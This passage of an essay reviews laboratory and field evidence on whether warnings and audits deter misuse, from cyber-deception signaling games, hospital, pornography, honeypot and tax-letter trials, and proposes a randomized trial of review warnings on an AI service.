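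Cheaper audits solve only part of the problem. If an audit costs 2, it is worth doing as long as at least one in 250 of these requests is misuse, which takes about 10 attackers a day. Without a binding commitment to audit, the manager cuts the audits when attackers fall below that number, and more attackers then return. The provider ends up deterring about 17 of the 27 attackers, because staff have no reason to audit unless the other 10 or so keep coming.

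Better information about potential offenders can weaken deterrence. *Information and Policing* (Ichihashi, 2025) models police who search for crime without committing to a plan in advance. If they know exactly how much each person stands to gain from crime, policing loses its deterrent effect. Roughly speaking, such police search only where they expect to find offenders, so they have no reason to keep searching a group that the searches have deterred. In this model, minimising crime requires preventing police from identifying the people with the most to gain. An AI provider that lets staff audit the requests they think are most likely to be misuse could have the same problem, which is another reason to have software select requests at random, at fixed rates.

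An attacker can also exploit a manager's doubts about warnings by waiting. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models an expert who warns a decision maker about possible attacks but has only noisy evidence of whether an attack is feasible. If the adversary delays, a justified warning looks like a false alarm, and the decision maker trusts the next one less. These warnings go to the defender, so they resemble a safety team asking management for more audits rather than a notice shown to a user.

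This can leave both the expert and the decision maker better off. An expert who knows that false alarms are likely is less tempted to exaggerate, which brings the expert's interests closer to the decision maker's. In other cases, both benefit from the expert's ability to exaggerate, because it leads to more defence and longer delays. But if an AI provider reviews its audit budget every quarter, an attacker who can wait may hold off until managers cut the budget after a few quiet months.

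### Ways to bind the provider

A provider can reduce the temptation to skip audits by committing in advance to pay for them. If it signs a one-year contract for 500 audits a day and owes the money whether or not it uses them, skipping an audit saves nothing. The temptation returns when the contract comes up for renewal. Hiring permanent reviewers is a weaker commitment, because a manager can move them to other work.

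Publishing the audit rate would tell attackers what to expect and make it more embarrassing for the provider to lower the rate. The useful figure is the share of warned requests that staff read. A provider could inflate this figure, for example by counting requests that only an AI model had read, so someone outside the company would need to check it.

An outside accountant could make that check without reading users' conversations. Each evening, the provider would give the accountant a list of the requests that triggered warnings that day, identified only by number. A public random number, drawn after the list is final, would then determine which requests staff must audit. The accountant could confirm that staff opened those requests, but not that they read them carefully.

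Outside testers could check the quality of the audits by sending their own misuse requests from accounts that staff don't recognise. If staff audit one in six warned requests and recognise the misuse, the chance that 25 such tests lead to no bans is only about 1%. Detecting a partial cut in the audit rate would take more tests. With 200, the testers should see about 33 bans at the promised rate and 17 if the provider has halved it. The tests would also give reviewers something to find, which could help them stay alert.

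Ban announcements are a weaker remedy because warned attackers who quit don't get banned. If the scheme works, the number of bans that follow a warning falls to zero, just as it would if the provider had stopped auditing. The provider could instead announce bans from tests or from occasional audits of unwarned requests. When staff catch someone who ignored a warning, the ban notice could mention the warning, so that he and anyone he tells know the two were connected.

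Disclosure can also help attackers. Suppose the invented service reports 10,089 flags, 3,027 warnings and 500 audits, and says that it audits one in six warned requests. Anyone can work out that it audits none of the 7,062 requests that were flagged but not warned. The provider can hide this by publishing only the audit rate for warned requests, or it can start auditing a few of the unwarned ones.

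### Players who ignored the warnings

Even if a provider keeps its promise, people may not respond as the theory predicts. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play an employee stealing company data. On each of 100 turns, a player chose one of six computers while two security analysts each watched one. Players could see each computer's reward, its penalty and the chance that an analyst was watching it.

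After choosing a computer, the player sometimes saw the message "This computer is being monitored!" and then decided whether to attack or withdraw. The message appeared whenever an analyst was watching and about half the time when none was, and about half of the warnings were false. Cranford and colleagues set these rates using the formula Xu and colleagues had derived for rational attackers, who should attack only when they see no warning.

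| Group | Players | Turns on which they attacked | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 98.4% | 100% |
| Warnings | 98 | 79.4% | 33% |
| Warnings, with the odds that each was false | 96 | 81.1% | 33% |

Players attacked less when warned, but they still attacked after more than 70% of warnings. They were no better than chance at telling true warnings from false ones, and their behaviour didn't change significantly over the four rounds. Telling them how often a warning was false made no clear difference. This is mildly encouraging for a provider that wants its warnings to state honestly how often they are false.

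The experiment is a harsh test of the theory because the formula makes the average gain from attacking after a warning exactly zero. A player who ignored every warning lost nothing on average, and total points didn't differ between the three groups. The 33% prediction therefore depends on the convention that an indifferent attacker quits. The result is a good reason not to set the odds right at the threshold, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a warning that made attacking clearly unprofitable.

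If attackers on the invented service ignored 72% of warnings, only about 8 of the 27 would quit. The provider would lose about 74 innocent users for each attacker deterred, instead of 21. But each day staff would catch about three of the attackers who went ahead, so the audits would no longer look pointless.

### How a false alarm is remembered

Cranford and colleagues explain the players' persistence with a computer model of memory. The model estimates the result of an attack by averaging similar past experiences, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. It also stores what the player expected as if it were another experience. Suppose a player expects to gain 6 points but loses 4. The loss alone should make him stop, but if he gives the expectation equal weight, the average is +1, so he attacks again.

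*Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) reports that a cognitive model that stored expectations attacked at close to the human rate of 79% of turns, while a version that didn't store them attacked on only about 49%.

An AI provider's warnings would give attackers even more chances to become overconfident. In the game, half of the players who ignored a warning met an analyst. Under the 30% scheme, only one in six attackers who ignore a warning is audited, and someone who ignores three has a 58% chance of never being audited. However, the players found out immediately whether an analyst had been watching, and a caught player took another turn. An attacker on an AI service may wait days without knowing whether staff have read his request, and a ban could end his attempts. The game's message was also often false,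 unlike a notice that a request "may" be reviewed.

Once people have stopped believing warnings, it is hard to restore their belief. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception* (2020), Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues tried to do this with 99 players by sometimes switching to blocks of ten turns in which every warning was true. Players became more likely to heed warnings, but the defender's results barely improved, because removing the false warnings also left more unwatched computers with no warning.

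About 44% of the players attacked on at least 95% of turns, even though almost all the warnings the program gave them were true. Nearly a quarter of this group said they ignored the message. By then, attacking after a warning usually lost them points, so indifference can't explain their behaviour. Some may have been trying to finish a low-paid task quickly. But some real attackers may also click through a warning without thinking, as many people do with other pop-ups.

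Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues proposed tailoring warnings to each person's history. Their model correctly predicted between 86% and 91% of a player's decisions in each round, although always guessing "attack" would have been right about 79% of the time. In simulations, tailored warnings cut attacks by only 2.7% on average. An AI provider would also have to recognise the same attacker over many attempts, which is difficult because attackers can open new accounts cheaply.

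### Warning less often

In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone* (2019), Cooney, Wang and colleagues used the same game to compare warnings designed for rational attackers with warnings based on how people actually behaved. They trained two kinds of machine-learning model on 17,786 decisions that players made after seeing a warning. In one model, the best predictor of whether a player would attack a computer was how often warnings appeared for it. In the second round, players ignored 83% of warnings on computers that showed them at least 77% of the time. Where warnings appeared less than 62% of the time, players ignored between 48% and 65% of them, depending on the other odds and payoffs.

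Cooney and colleagues then tried several policies on new players. The simplest policy cut the warnings for every computer by a quarter, without changing the share that were false. Some watched computers gave no warning, so a player who saw none could still lose points. Players heeded the remaining warnings more often, and the defender did better overall than with the policy designed for rational attackers.

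The policies based on the learned models did better still. They warned often on computers with small rewards and penalties, but less often on those with larger ones. In the last round, one of these policies warned as often as the rational policy and still got better results, apparently because warning less often in earlier rounds had made its warnings more believable.

Warning less often also has a drawback. More than 96% of players attacked when they saw no warning, and by the last round the uniform cut did worse than the policy for rational attackers. Suppose the invented service warns 22.5% of flagged requests instead of 30% and moves the spare audits to requests without a warning. The change helps only if attackers become at least a third more likely to heed a warning. If 28% heeded it before, more than 37% would have to heed it now.

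Occasional audits of unwarned requests may also make warnings more effective. In *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) left out 30% of the warnings that the game would normally have shown and added some where it would have shown none. The 101 players attacked less often than those in the earlier experiment. Losing points without a warning made players more cautious when they did see one, but they kept attacking when they saw none. Cranford and colleagues suggest that players took the missing warning for a mistake and remembered the loss as if a warning had come first. The game's instructions had told players that they were safe when no warning appeared, so the effect might be weaker where people haven't been told this.

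### What players did with the odds

In *What Attackers Know and What They Have to Lose* (2020), Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues had 396 people play a game about attacking computers, and told only about half of them the chance that an analyst was watching each computer. Players who knew the odds attacked more often. They used the odds to avoid the most closely watched computers, while the others chose computers with high rewards and low penalties, which led them to ones that analysts watched more. The difference was small, and it was clear only among players who started the game with no points.

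An AI provider has a reason to publish a single audit rate for all requests that trigger a warning and keep the rates for individual subjects private. If an attacker learned that staff audited requests about hacking twice as often as those about fraud, he might switch to fraud. A single rate would help him much less in choosing a subject.

The same experiment supports the idea that people with something to lose are easier to deter. Some players started with 100 points they could lose. When these players could also see the odds, they attacked less in the first two rounds than players who started with nothing. The difference disappeared later, probably because the others had earned points of their own by then.

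### An S-shaped response

A rational attacker stops at an exact threshold, but real people respond more gradually. Hernández, Neeman and Zultan (2023), in *Deterrence of Unwanted Behavior*, assume that a person's threshold varies from one choice to the next around an average, μ, with a standard deviation of σ. The chance that he breaks the rule when the probability of a sanction is p is then

1 − Φ((p − μ)/σ),

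where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a graph, this is a falling S-shape. Violations hardly change at first, fall steeply around μ and then level off.

A laboratory experiment with 250 people in Valencia tested the effect of splitting enforcement into high and low levels. Each person made 200 choices between a safe payment of 5 units and a gamble that stood for breaking a rule. In half of the rounds, the chance of a sanction was always 60%. In the other half, a red circle appeared 56% of the time and meant a certain sanction, while a blue circle meant a one-in-twelve chance, so the average was almost the same. Participants had to learn these odds from experience. The paper's introduction gives the constant rate as 30%, but the experiment used 60% for every group.

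Each of the five groups faced a different gain and loss. The table compares the share of choices that broke the rule with the share expected from a rational player who knew the odds and cared only about average winnings. The observed rates are calculated from the paper's regression.

| Gain / loss | Rational, even | Rational, split | Observed, even | Observed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 / −50 | 0% | 0–44% | 12% | 20% |
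| +10 / −30 | 0% | 44% | 14% | 26% |
| +30 / −30 | 0% | 44% | 33% | 33% |
| +30 / −10 | 100% | 44% | 45% | 39% |
| +50 / −10 | 100% | 44% | 59% | 43% |

Splitting clearly helped when the temptation was strongest and clearly hurt in the two groups where it was weakest. In the middle group it made no difference, although a rational player would have broken the rule much more often. The improvement with a gain of 30 and a loss of 10 was too small to be sure of. Splitting worked in roughly the cases where it should in theory, but its effects were much smaller. With the strongest temptation, it cut violations by about 17 percentage points, compared with 56 in theory.

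The S-shape also changes how many users a provider should warn. Suppose attackers' thresholds average one in six, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Under the 30% scheme, only half of the warned attackers would quit, so the provider would deter 15% of attacks. If the provider instead warned about 22% of flagged requests and audited 23% of those, about 88% of the warned attackers would quit. This would deter nearly 20% of attacks with the same number of audits.

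Cutting the loss from 50 to 30 when the gain was 10 raised violations under even enforcement only from 12% to 14%. Changes in the gain had a significant influence on whether splitting helped, but changes in the loss did not. If a provider announces harsher penalties to deter more misuse, attackers may respond less strongly than the formula G/(G + L) implies.

The red circle was also a stronger signal than a provider with few auditors could send, because it always meant a sanction. The experiment shows that people can learn to respond to different levels of enforcement, but it didn't test a warning that leads to an audit only one time in six.

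### Players and real attackers

The players risked very little. Those in the 2021 experiment received $1 plus two cents per point, so a player who ignored a warning and lost five points gave up at most ten cents. They couldn't lose a job or face prosecution, and the instructions told them to steal. A hospital employee or a security consultant would probably take a warning much more seriously.

Professional attackers might respond less to a warning. Cranford, Ou and colleagues acknowledge that their players lacked a professional's expertise and motivation, and think professionals might cope better with uncertainty. Professionals could also pool their experience or use throwaway accounts to find out how often staff review flagged requests.

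The number of attempts also matters. Cranford, Tambe and colleagues point out that some real attackers may try only a few times, while each of their players had 100 turns. Someone seeing his first warning has no experience of false alarms, so his decision will depend more on the warning's wording and what he has heard about the provider. The players probably most resemble people who repeatedly misuse cheap accounts, and the theory already predicts that warnings will do little to deter such people.

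## What field trials of monitoring warnings found

Researchers have also tested warnings on people with more at stake than the laboratory players, including hospital staff, men looking for pornography, computer intruders and taxpayers. None of these trials reproduced the whole signaling game, but several tested parts of it.

### Hospital staff who had already looked

The setting closest to Yan and colleagues' is a large academic medical centre, described by Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system detected 444 employees opening patient records without permission. Of these, 219 were chosen at random to get an email the same night, saying that the centre had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised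 access is a privacy violation. The other 225 got no email.

By the end of July, 4 of the warned employees (2%) had done it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%). Calculated from these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 32 to 45 percentage points.

This effect is much larger than any other trial found, but the email came after the centre had caught the employee. Telling someone "we saw what you did" is a stronger warning than "your access may be investigated", because it suggests they will be caught next time too. The email also included the rule, which some employees may not have known. The centre bans staff from opening even a relative's record without written authorisation.

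The trial also provides little evidence about first offences. In the group without emails, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the first one, so the email mostly stopped people from going back to a record they had already seen. The email was more like the notices AI providers send after confirming a violation than a warning shown before the answer. Because the centre later verified that all 444 had broken the rules, the trial can't show how many innocent employees a warning would deter.

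The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomised, but the text describes random selection. The statistical methods section mentions a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seems to be left over from a different paper. One author works at Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Even so, the difference between 2% and 40% is very unlikely to be due to chance. A more serious concern is that the trial counted repeats by employee, so anyone who continued under a colleague's login would have appeared to stop.

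### Warnings shown before a click

*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a warning shown beforehand could stop people from looking for child sexual abuse material, using "barely legal" pornography as a lawful substitute. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, the researchers built a real bodybuilding website, advertised it to Australian men aged 18 to 30, and placed a fake advertisement for a pornography site on it. Visitors who clicked on the advertisement didn't know they were in a study.

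A computer sent 100 of the 419 visitors straight to the fake site's entrance page. The rest first saw one of four full-screen warnings. Two were about harm to the viewer or to the women shown, and the other two were "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users" and "Viewing this material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest". The researchers then counted how many visitors tried to enter.

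Without a warning, 27% of people turned back. With the message about arrest, 52% did, an increase of 25 points (95% confidence interval roughly 12 to 38). The message about police tracking was nearly as effective. Of the people who saw the weaker of the two messages about harm, 38% turned back. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so even the 14-point gap between that message and the one about arrest could be due to chance.

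A later experiment used a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded sexual images of women. Some visitors saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. The warning cut the share who tried to enter the site from 60% to 43%. With 102 unwarned visitors and 177 warned ones, the true reduction could plausibly be from 5 to 29 percentage points.

These results suggest that a warning can stop a sizeable minority of people at the moment of decision, but not necessarily because they fear the police. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared a deterrent message with therapeutic ones. About 65% of visitors who saw the deterrent message turned back, as did about 60% of those who saw the more effective therapeutic message, a difference well within chance. The published odds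 ratios imply that 73 of the 100 unwarned visitors tried to enter, the same number as in the 2021 trial, so the two papers may share a control group and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Some of the effect could also come from the interruption, because warned visitors had to dismiss an extra screen and no group saw a neutral screen. In the 2021 trial, every warning also began with a statement that the women were just above legal age but might look younger, which may have put off some men who had expected something else.

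### Intruders that turned out to be programs

For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up computers at a US university for intruders to break into. Once an intruder got in, the computer randomly either displayed a warning or didn't. The warning, several sentences long, threatened criminal and civil penalties and said that the university monitored the system and might pass evidence to the police. The researchers recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in the first experiment and 3,768 on 502 in the second.

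The warning didn't make intruders leave immediately or come back less often, but it shortened their visits. Later trials had mixed results. In 2013, Wilson and colleagues tried a shorter banner on 660 computers and found no significant effect on whether intruders typed commands during their first visit. *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) notes that intruders who saw the banner in that trial typed fewer commands during longer first visits and during later visits. It also describes a 2014 study by Jones in which a moral appeal reduced activity and a legal threat increased it, although those results weren't statistically significant.

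Testa and colleagues found that warning banners had no overall effect on whether intruders explored the computer or changed file permissions. Their study covered 502 computers over six months, as did Maimon and colleagues' second experiment, so it looks like a new analysis of the same intrusions. CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective", with a small effect on the length of visits. *Empirical Studies Based on Honeypots for Characterizing Attackers Behavior*, a 2015 dissertation by Sobesto, one of Maimon's co-authors, concludes that deterrence "does not work".

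*Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things* (Vetterl, 2020) offers a better explanation for the shorter visits. Vetterl repeated the experiment for a year on the same university network and added a group of computers that displayed meaningless Latin text as long as the warning. The warning had no deterrent effect. Most of the visitors were automated programs, which a warning can't deter. A second year-long experiment required visitors to solve a puzzle designed to stop bots, and it found orders of magnitude fewer humans than earlier researchers had assumed.

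A program may still leave early because a long message keeps it from finding the command prompt. After breaking in, it searches the computer's reply for the symbol that marks the prompt. Vetterl gives the example of Mirai, which stores only 256 characters of the reply. The first two sentences of Maimon and colleagues' banner would exceed that limit, while Wilson and colleagues' entire banner, at under 100 characters, would fit. Mirai appeared after these trials, but earlier programs could have had similar limits. In Stockman and colleagues' replication, which Vetterl cites, visits averaged 15 seconds with a banner and 23 without. Such short visits also seem more like software than a person weighing the legal risk.

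An AI provider could make the same mistake. If an attacker's program stops working because it can't handle a dialog box, the provider's records will show an abandoned request, as if the warning had deterred someone. The apparent effect would last only until the attacker fixed the program.

### Letters that threaten a tax audit

Tax authorities have run much larger trials. In January 1995, Minnesota's Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers before they filed. It told them that it would examine both their state and federal returns, and might look at earlier years if it found irregularities (Coleman, 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*). The department did begin examining all the returns.

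Among people with low and middle incomes, who make up 97% of taxpayers, those who got the letter increased their state tax payments by $87 more than a control group did (standard error $36). The sample contained an unusually high share of people likely to evade, and adjusting for this reduces the increase to $41 (standard error $24), so it could be zero. The amount still owed at filing, a more precise measure, rose by $51 (standard error $18). People with business or farm income who paid estimated tax have more opportunity to hide income, and they responded most strongly, paying $186 more, or almost 10%.

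People with high incomes responded differently. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) found that their reported income fell sharply compared with the control group's. Blumenthal and colleagues suggest that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation, which would make a low figure a sensible opening offer. Coleman is more cautious because a few very large changes in income make this group's averages unreliable. If the negotiation explanation is right, a warning can lead a sophisticated person to prepare for the audit instead of complying. A skilled attacker on an AI service might likewise respond to a warning by inventing a research project to justify the request.

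The Minnesota control group got no letter, so the trial can't fully separate the threat from the surprise of hearing from the tax authority. The department sent a plain letter with phone numbers to another 600 people and found no significant effect, but Coleman says this group was too small to show one.

Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, solved this problem by working with Uruguay's tax authority to send a letter to all 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in their study. In the main experiment, 2,064 firms got a routine letter, and the others got the same letter with an extra paragraph. The table shows how much more value-added tax the firms that got the extra paragraph paid than those that got the routine letter.

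| Extra paragraph | Firms | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit and size of the fine | 10,272 | +7.0% | about half, not significant |
| Evading tax doubles the chance of an audit | 2,039 | +7.1% | about half |
| What the government could buy if people evaded less | 2,017 | +5.1% | +0.4%, not significant |

All three first-year effects are statistically significant, though the last only barely (p = 0.043). Firms evaded an estimated 26% of this tax, so a 7% increase is large.

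### Firms that didn't respond to the odds

Bérgolo and colleagues also varied the chance of an audit quoted in their letters, without deceiving anyone. For each letter, they drew a random sample of 50 similar firms and quoted the share that the authority had audited. Because the samples were small, the quoted chance of an audit within three years ranged from 2% to 25%, and two nearly identical firms could receive quite different figures. The quoted fine varied in the same way, from 15% to 68% of the unpaid tax.

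Neither figure made any detectable difference. Firms told that their chance of an audit was 2% increased their payments about as much as firms told it was 25%. In Bérgolo and colleagues' preferred version of the standard economic model, each extra percentage point in the chance of an audit should raise payments by about 4.5%. The trial rules out an increase of more than about 0.4% for each percentage point added to the chance stated in the letter. Firms may not have fully believed the letter, but that could hardly explain a tenfold gap between the model's prediction and the result.

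In a separate group of about 4,000 high-risk firms, the tax authority told half that they had a 25% chance of an audit the following year and the other half that they had a 50% chance. It committed to auditing them at those rates. The firms given the 50% chance paid slightly more tax, but the difference wasn't significant.

In a survey nine months later, firms that hadn't received the audit figures estimated their chance of an audit at 41% on average, when the true figure was about 12%. The letter lowered the estimate to 35%. A firm that calculated its odds should have responded by paying less, but the firms that received the letter paid more. Bérgolo and colleagues think the mention of an audit frightened owners into complying regardless of the probability.

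A firm that evades $1 of tax keeps the dollar if it isn't audited. If it is caught, it repays the dollar and loses another 31 cents. Evasion is therefore profitable on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds 1/1.31, or about 76%, which is far above even the exaggerated 41%. On this calculation nearly every firm should evade all it can, yet firms pay about three-quarters of what they owe.

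For an AI provider, this suggests that a warning would stop some users even if the review rate were far below the one-in-six audit rate in the standard example, and that advertising a higher rate might achieve little. But the letters went to business owners who had been on the tax register for an average of fifteen years and whom the authority could easily find. Each owner also got only one letter, whereas someone who misuses an AI every day through throwaway accounts would have many chances to notice that nothing happens after a warning.

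### Fear, conscience or surprise

The trials differ in what they varied, which limits what each can show about why warnings work.

| Trial | Stated chance of review | Threatened sanction | Comparison message with no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital emails | Not stated | None | None |
| Pornography warnings | Not stated | Arrest, in some groups | Harm, or therapeutic messages |
| Intruder banners | Not varied | Legal penalties | Meaningless text, in Vetterl's version |
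| Minnesota letters | 100% | Review of earlier years | Two moral appeals, and a plain letter |
| Uruguay letters | 2% to 25%, or 25% against 50% | Fines of 15% to 68% | Routine letter, and a moral appeal |

Surprise alone can't explain the Uruguayan result, because firms that got the routine letter were just as surprised to hear from the tax authority. Surprise could still explain some of the effect in Minnesota and on the pornography site.

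Moral appeals worked surprisingly well in several trials. The Uruguayan paragraph about public spending raised payments by 5.1%, which isn't clearly less than the 7.0% from the audit figures. Minnesota sent each of two appeals to about 20,000 people. A letter about what taxes pay for had no detectable effect, but one saying that most of their neighbours pay honestly raised payments modestly. Coleman points out that some recipients may have read even these letters as a hint that an audit was coming. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a moral appeal from that of an implied threat.

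Fear seems to matter most for how long a warning's effect lasts. In Uruguay, the moral appeal had stopped working by the second year, while the audit messages kept about half their effect. The hospital emails still seemed to work months later. There were only four repeat violations, all between 20 and 70 days after the first violation.

Warnings may become less effective with repetition. From March 2022 to August 2023, Pornhub showed a warning and a chatbot offering help to UK users who searched for sexual images of children. IWF, a charity, helped to build the chatbot, and its *reThink Chatbot evaluation* attributes a fall in such searches to the intervention. The slides for *reThink Chatbot* add that the effect diminished over time. Because the main evidence is a trend in searches over the period, other changes could have contributed to the fall.

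Few of the trials could show whether people misbehaved elsewhere instead. Bérgolo and colleagues checked whether firms made up for paying more value-added tax by evading other taxes, and found that they paid 8.6% more in those taxes too. This is reassuring, but an attacker can switch chatbots more easily than a firm can switch tax authorities. Prichard and colleagues didn't track the men who turned back, and those men might have quickly found another site.

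### No comparable trial on an AI service

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have warned a random subset of chatbot or image generator users and measured whether they misused the tool less. A related study, *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025), sent automated requests for pictures of the candidates to three image generators every week for the last three months of the campaign. This tested what the platforms allow, but automated requests can't show how a person would react to a warning. Other researchers have tested labels that tell viewers an image is AI-generated, but these labels are aimed at the audience rather than the person who made the image.

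An AI provider could run the missing trial fairly cheaply, since it already flags requests, has reviewers and can show different users different screens.

### A trial that an AI provider could run

The trial should include only requests that the provider flags but would answer anyway. It should assign people rather than single requests to groups, and keep all the accounts the provider can link to one person in the same group. Otherwise an attacker could retry until they landed in a group without warnings.

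On the invented service, with about 10,000 flags a day and 500 audits, the provider could assign enough users to put 1,000 flagged requests a day in each of three groups:

- **Silence:** the user gets the answer as usual.
- **Pause:** a box says "Please confirm this request. Would you like to proceed?"
- **Warning:** the same box says "Staff may review this request. Would you like to proceed?"

Staff would audit a random one in six requests in every group, which uses all 500 audits. They would see only the text of the request, not its group or whether the user continued. This would let them count attackers who quit as well as those who went ahead, provided the company promises not to punish anyone for an abandoned request.

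The pause is a control, like Vetterl's Latin text. If attackers quit equally often at the pause box and the warning box, the interruption is stopping them and the threat of review adds nothing. A program that fails at any dialog box would fail at both, so its failures wouldn't be mistaken for deterrence. A fourth group could see a moral reminder if the provider had enough audit capacity.

The main difficulty is that attacks are rare. Each group would contain about nine attacks a day, and the audits would find only one or two of them. Suppose 28% of attackers quit at the warning, as in the laboratory, and 10% quit at the pause. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the provider would need about 71 audited attacks in each group, which would take around seven weeks to collect. If the true figures were 20% and 15%, it would need about 900 in each group, which would take 20 months.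 A service with ten times as many flags and audits could finish the longer trial in two months.

The provider could measure the burden on innocent users much sooner. More than 99% of flagged requests are innocent, so it could estimate the share of honest people who quit at each box without having to audit their requests. A week's data would give that share to within about one percentage point. The provider should also check whether these people use the service less over the following months.

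Attackers who quit after a warning may come back, so the provider should keep auditing each group's flagged requests at the same rate for at least three months and count how much misuse it still answers, including on linked accounts. Warned attackers have more reason than unwarned ones to hide behind a new account, and if the provider misses those accounts, the warning will look more effective than it is. Searching all accounts for close copies of abandoned requests could find some of these attackers, but would miss those who reword their requests. Another provider could run the same search on its own service to see whether some attackers had moved there.

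The medical centre in Jiang and colleagues' trial postponed all discipline until the end, so that punishment wouldn't affect the results. An AI provider couldn't responsibly wait three months to ban a dangerous user. It should ban people as it normally would and include the effect of those bans in the comparison. Silent review might then prevent more misuse than warnings, if the attackers it catches would otherwise have returned.

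A second stage could test whether the odds matter. The provider could tell half of the warned users that staff review one in six such requests and the other half that staff review one in three. It would then audit at those rates. With 500 requests a day in each half, this would take about 83 extra audits a day. If the attackers behaved like Uruguayan firms, both halves would quit equally often. If they behaved like the attacker in the signaling game, raising the odds would affect only those whose thresholds lay between the two rates.
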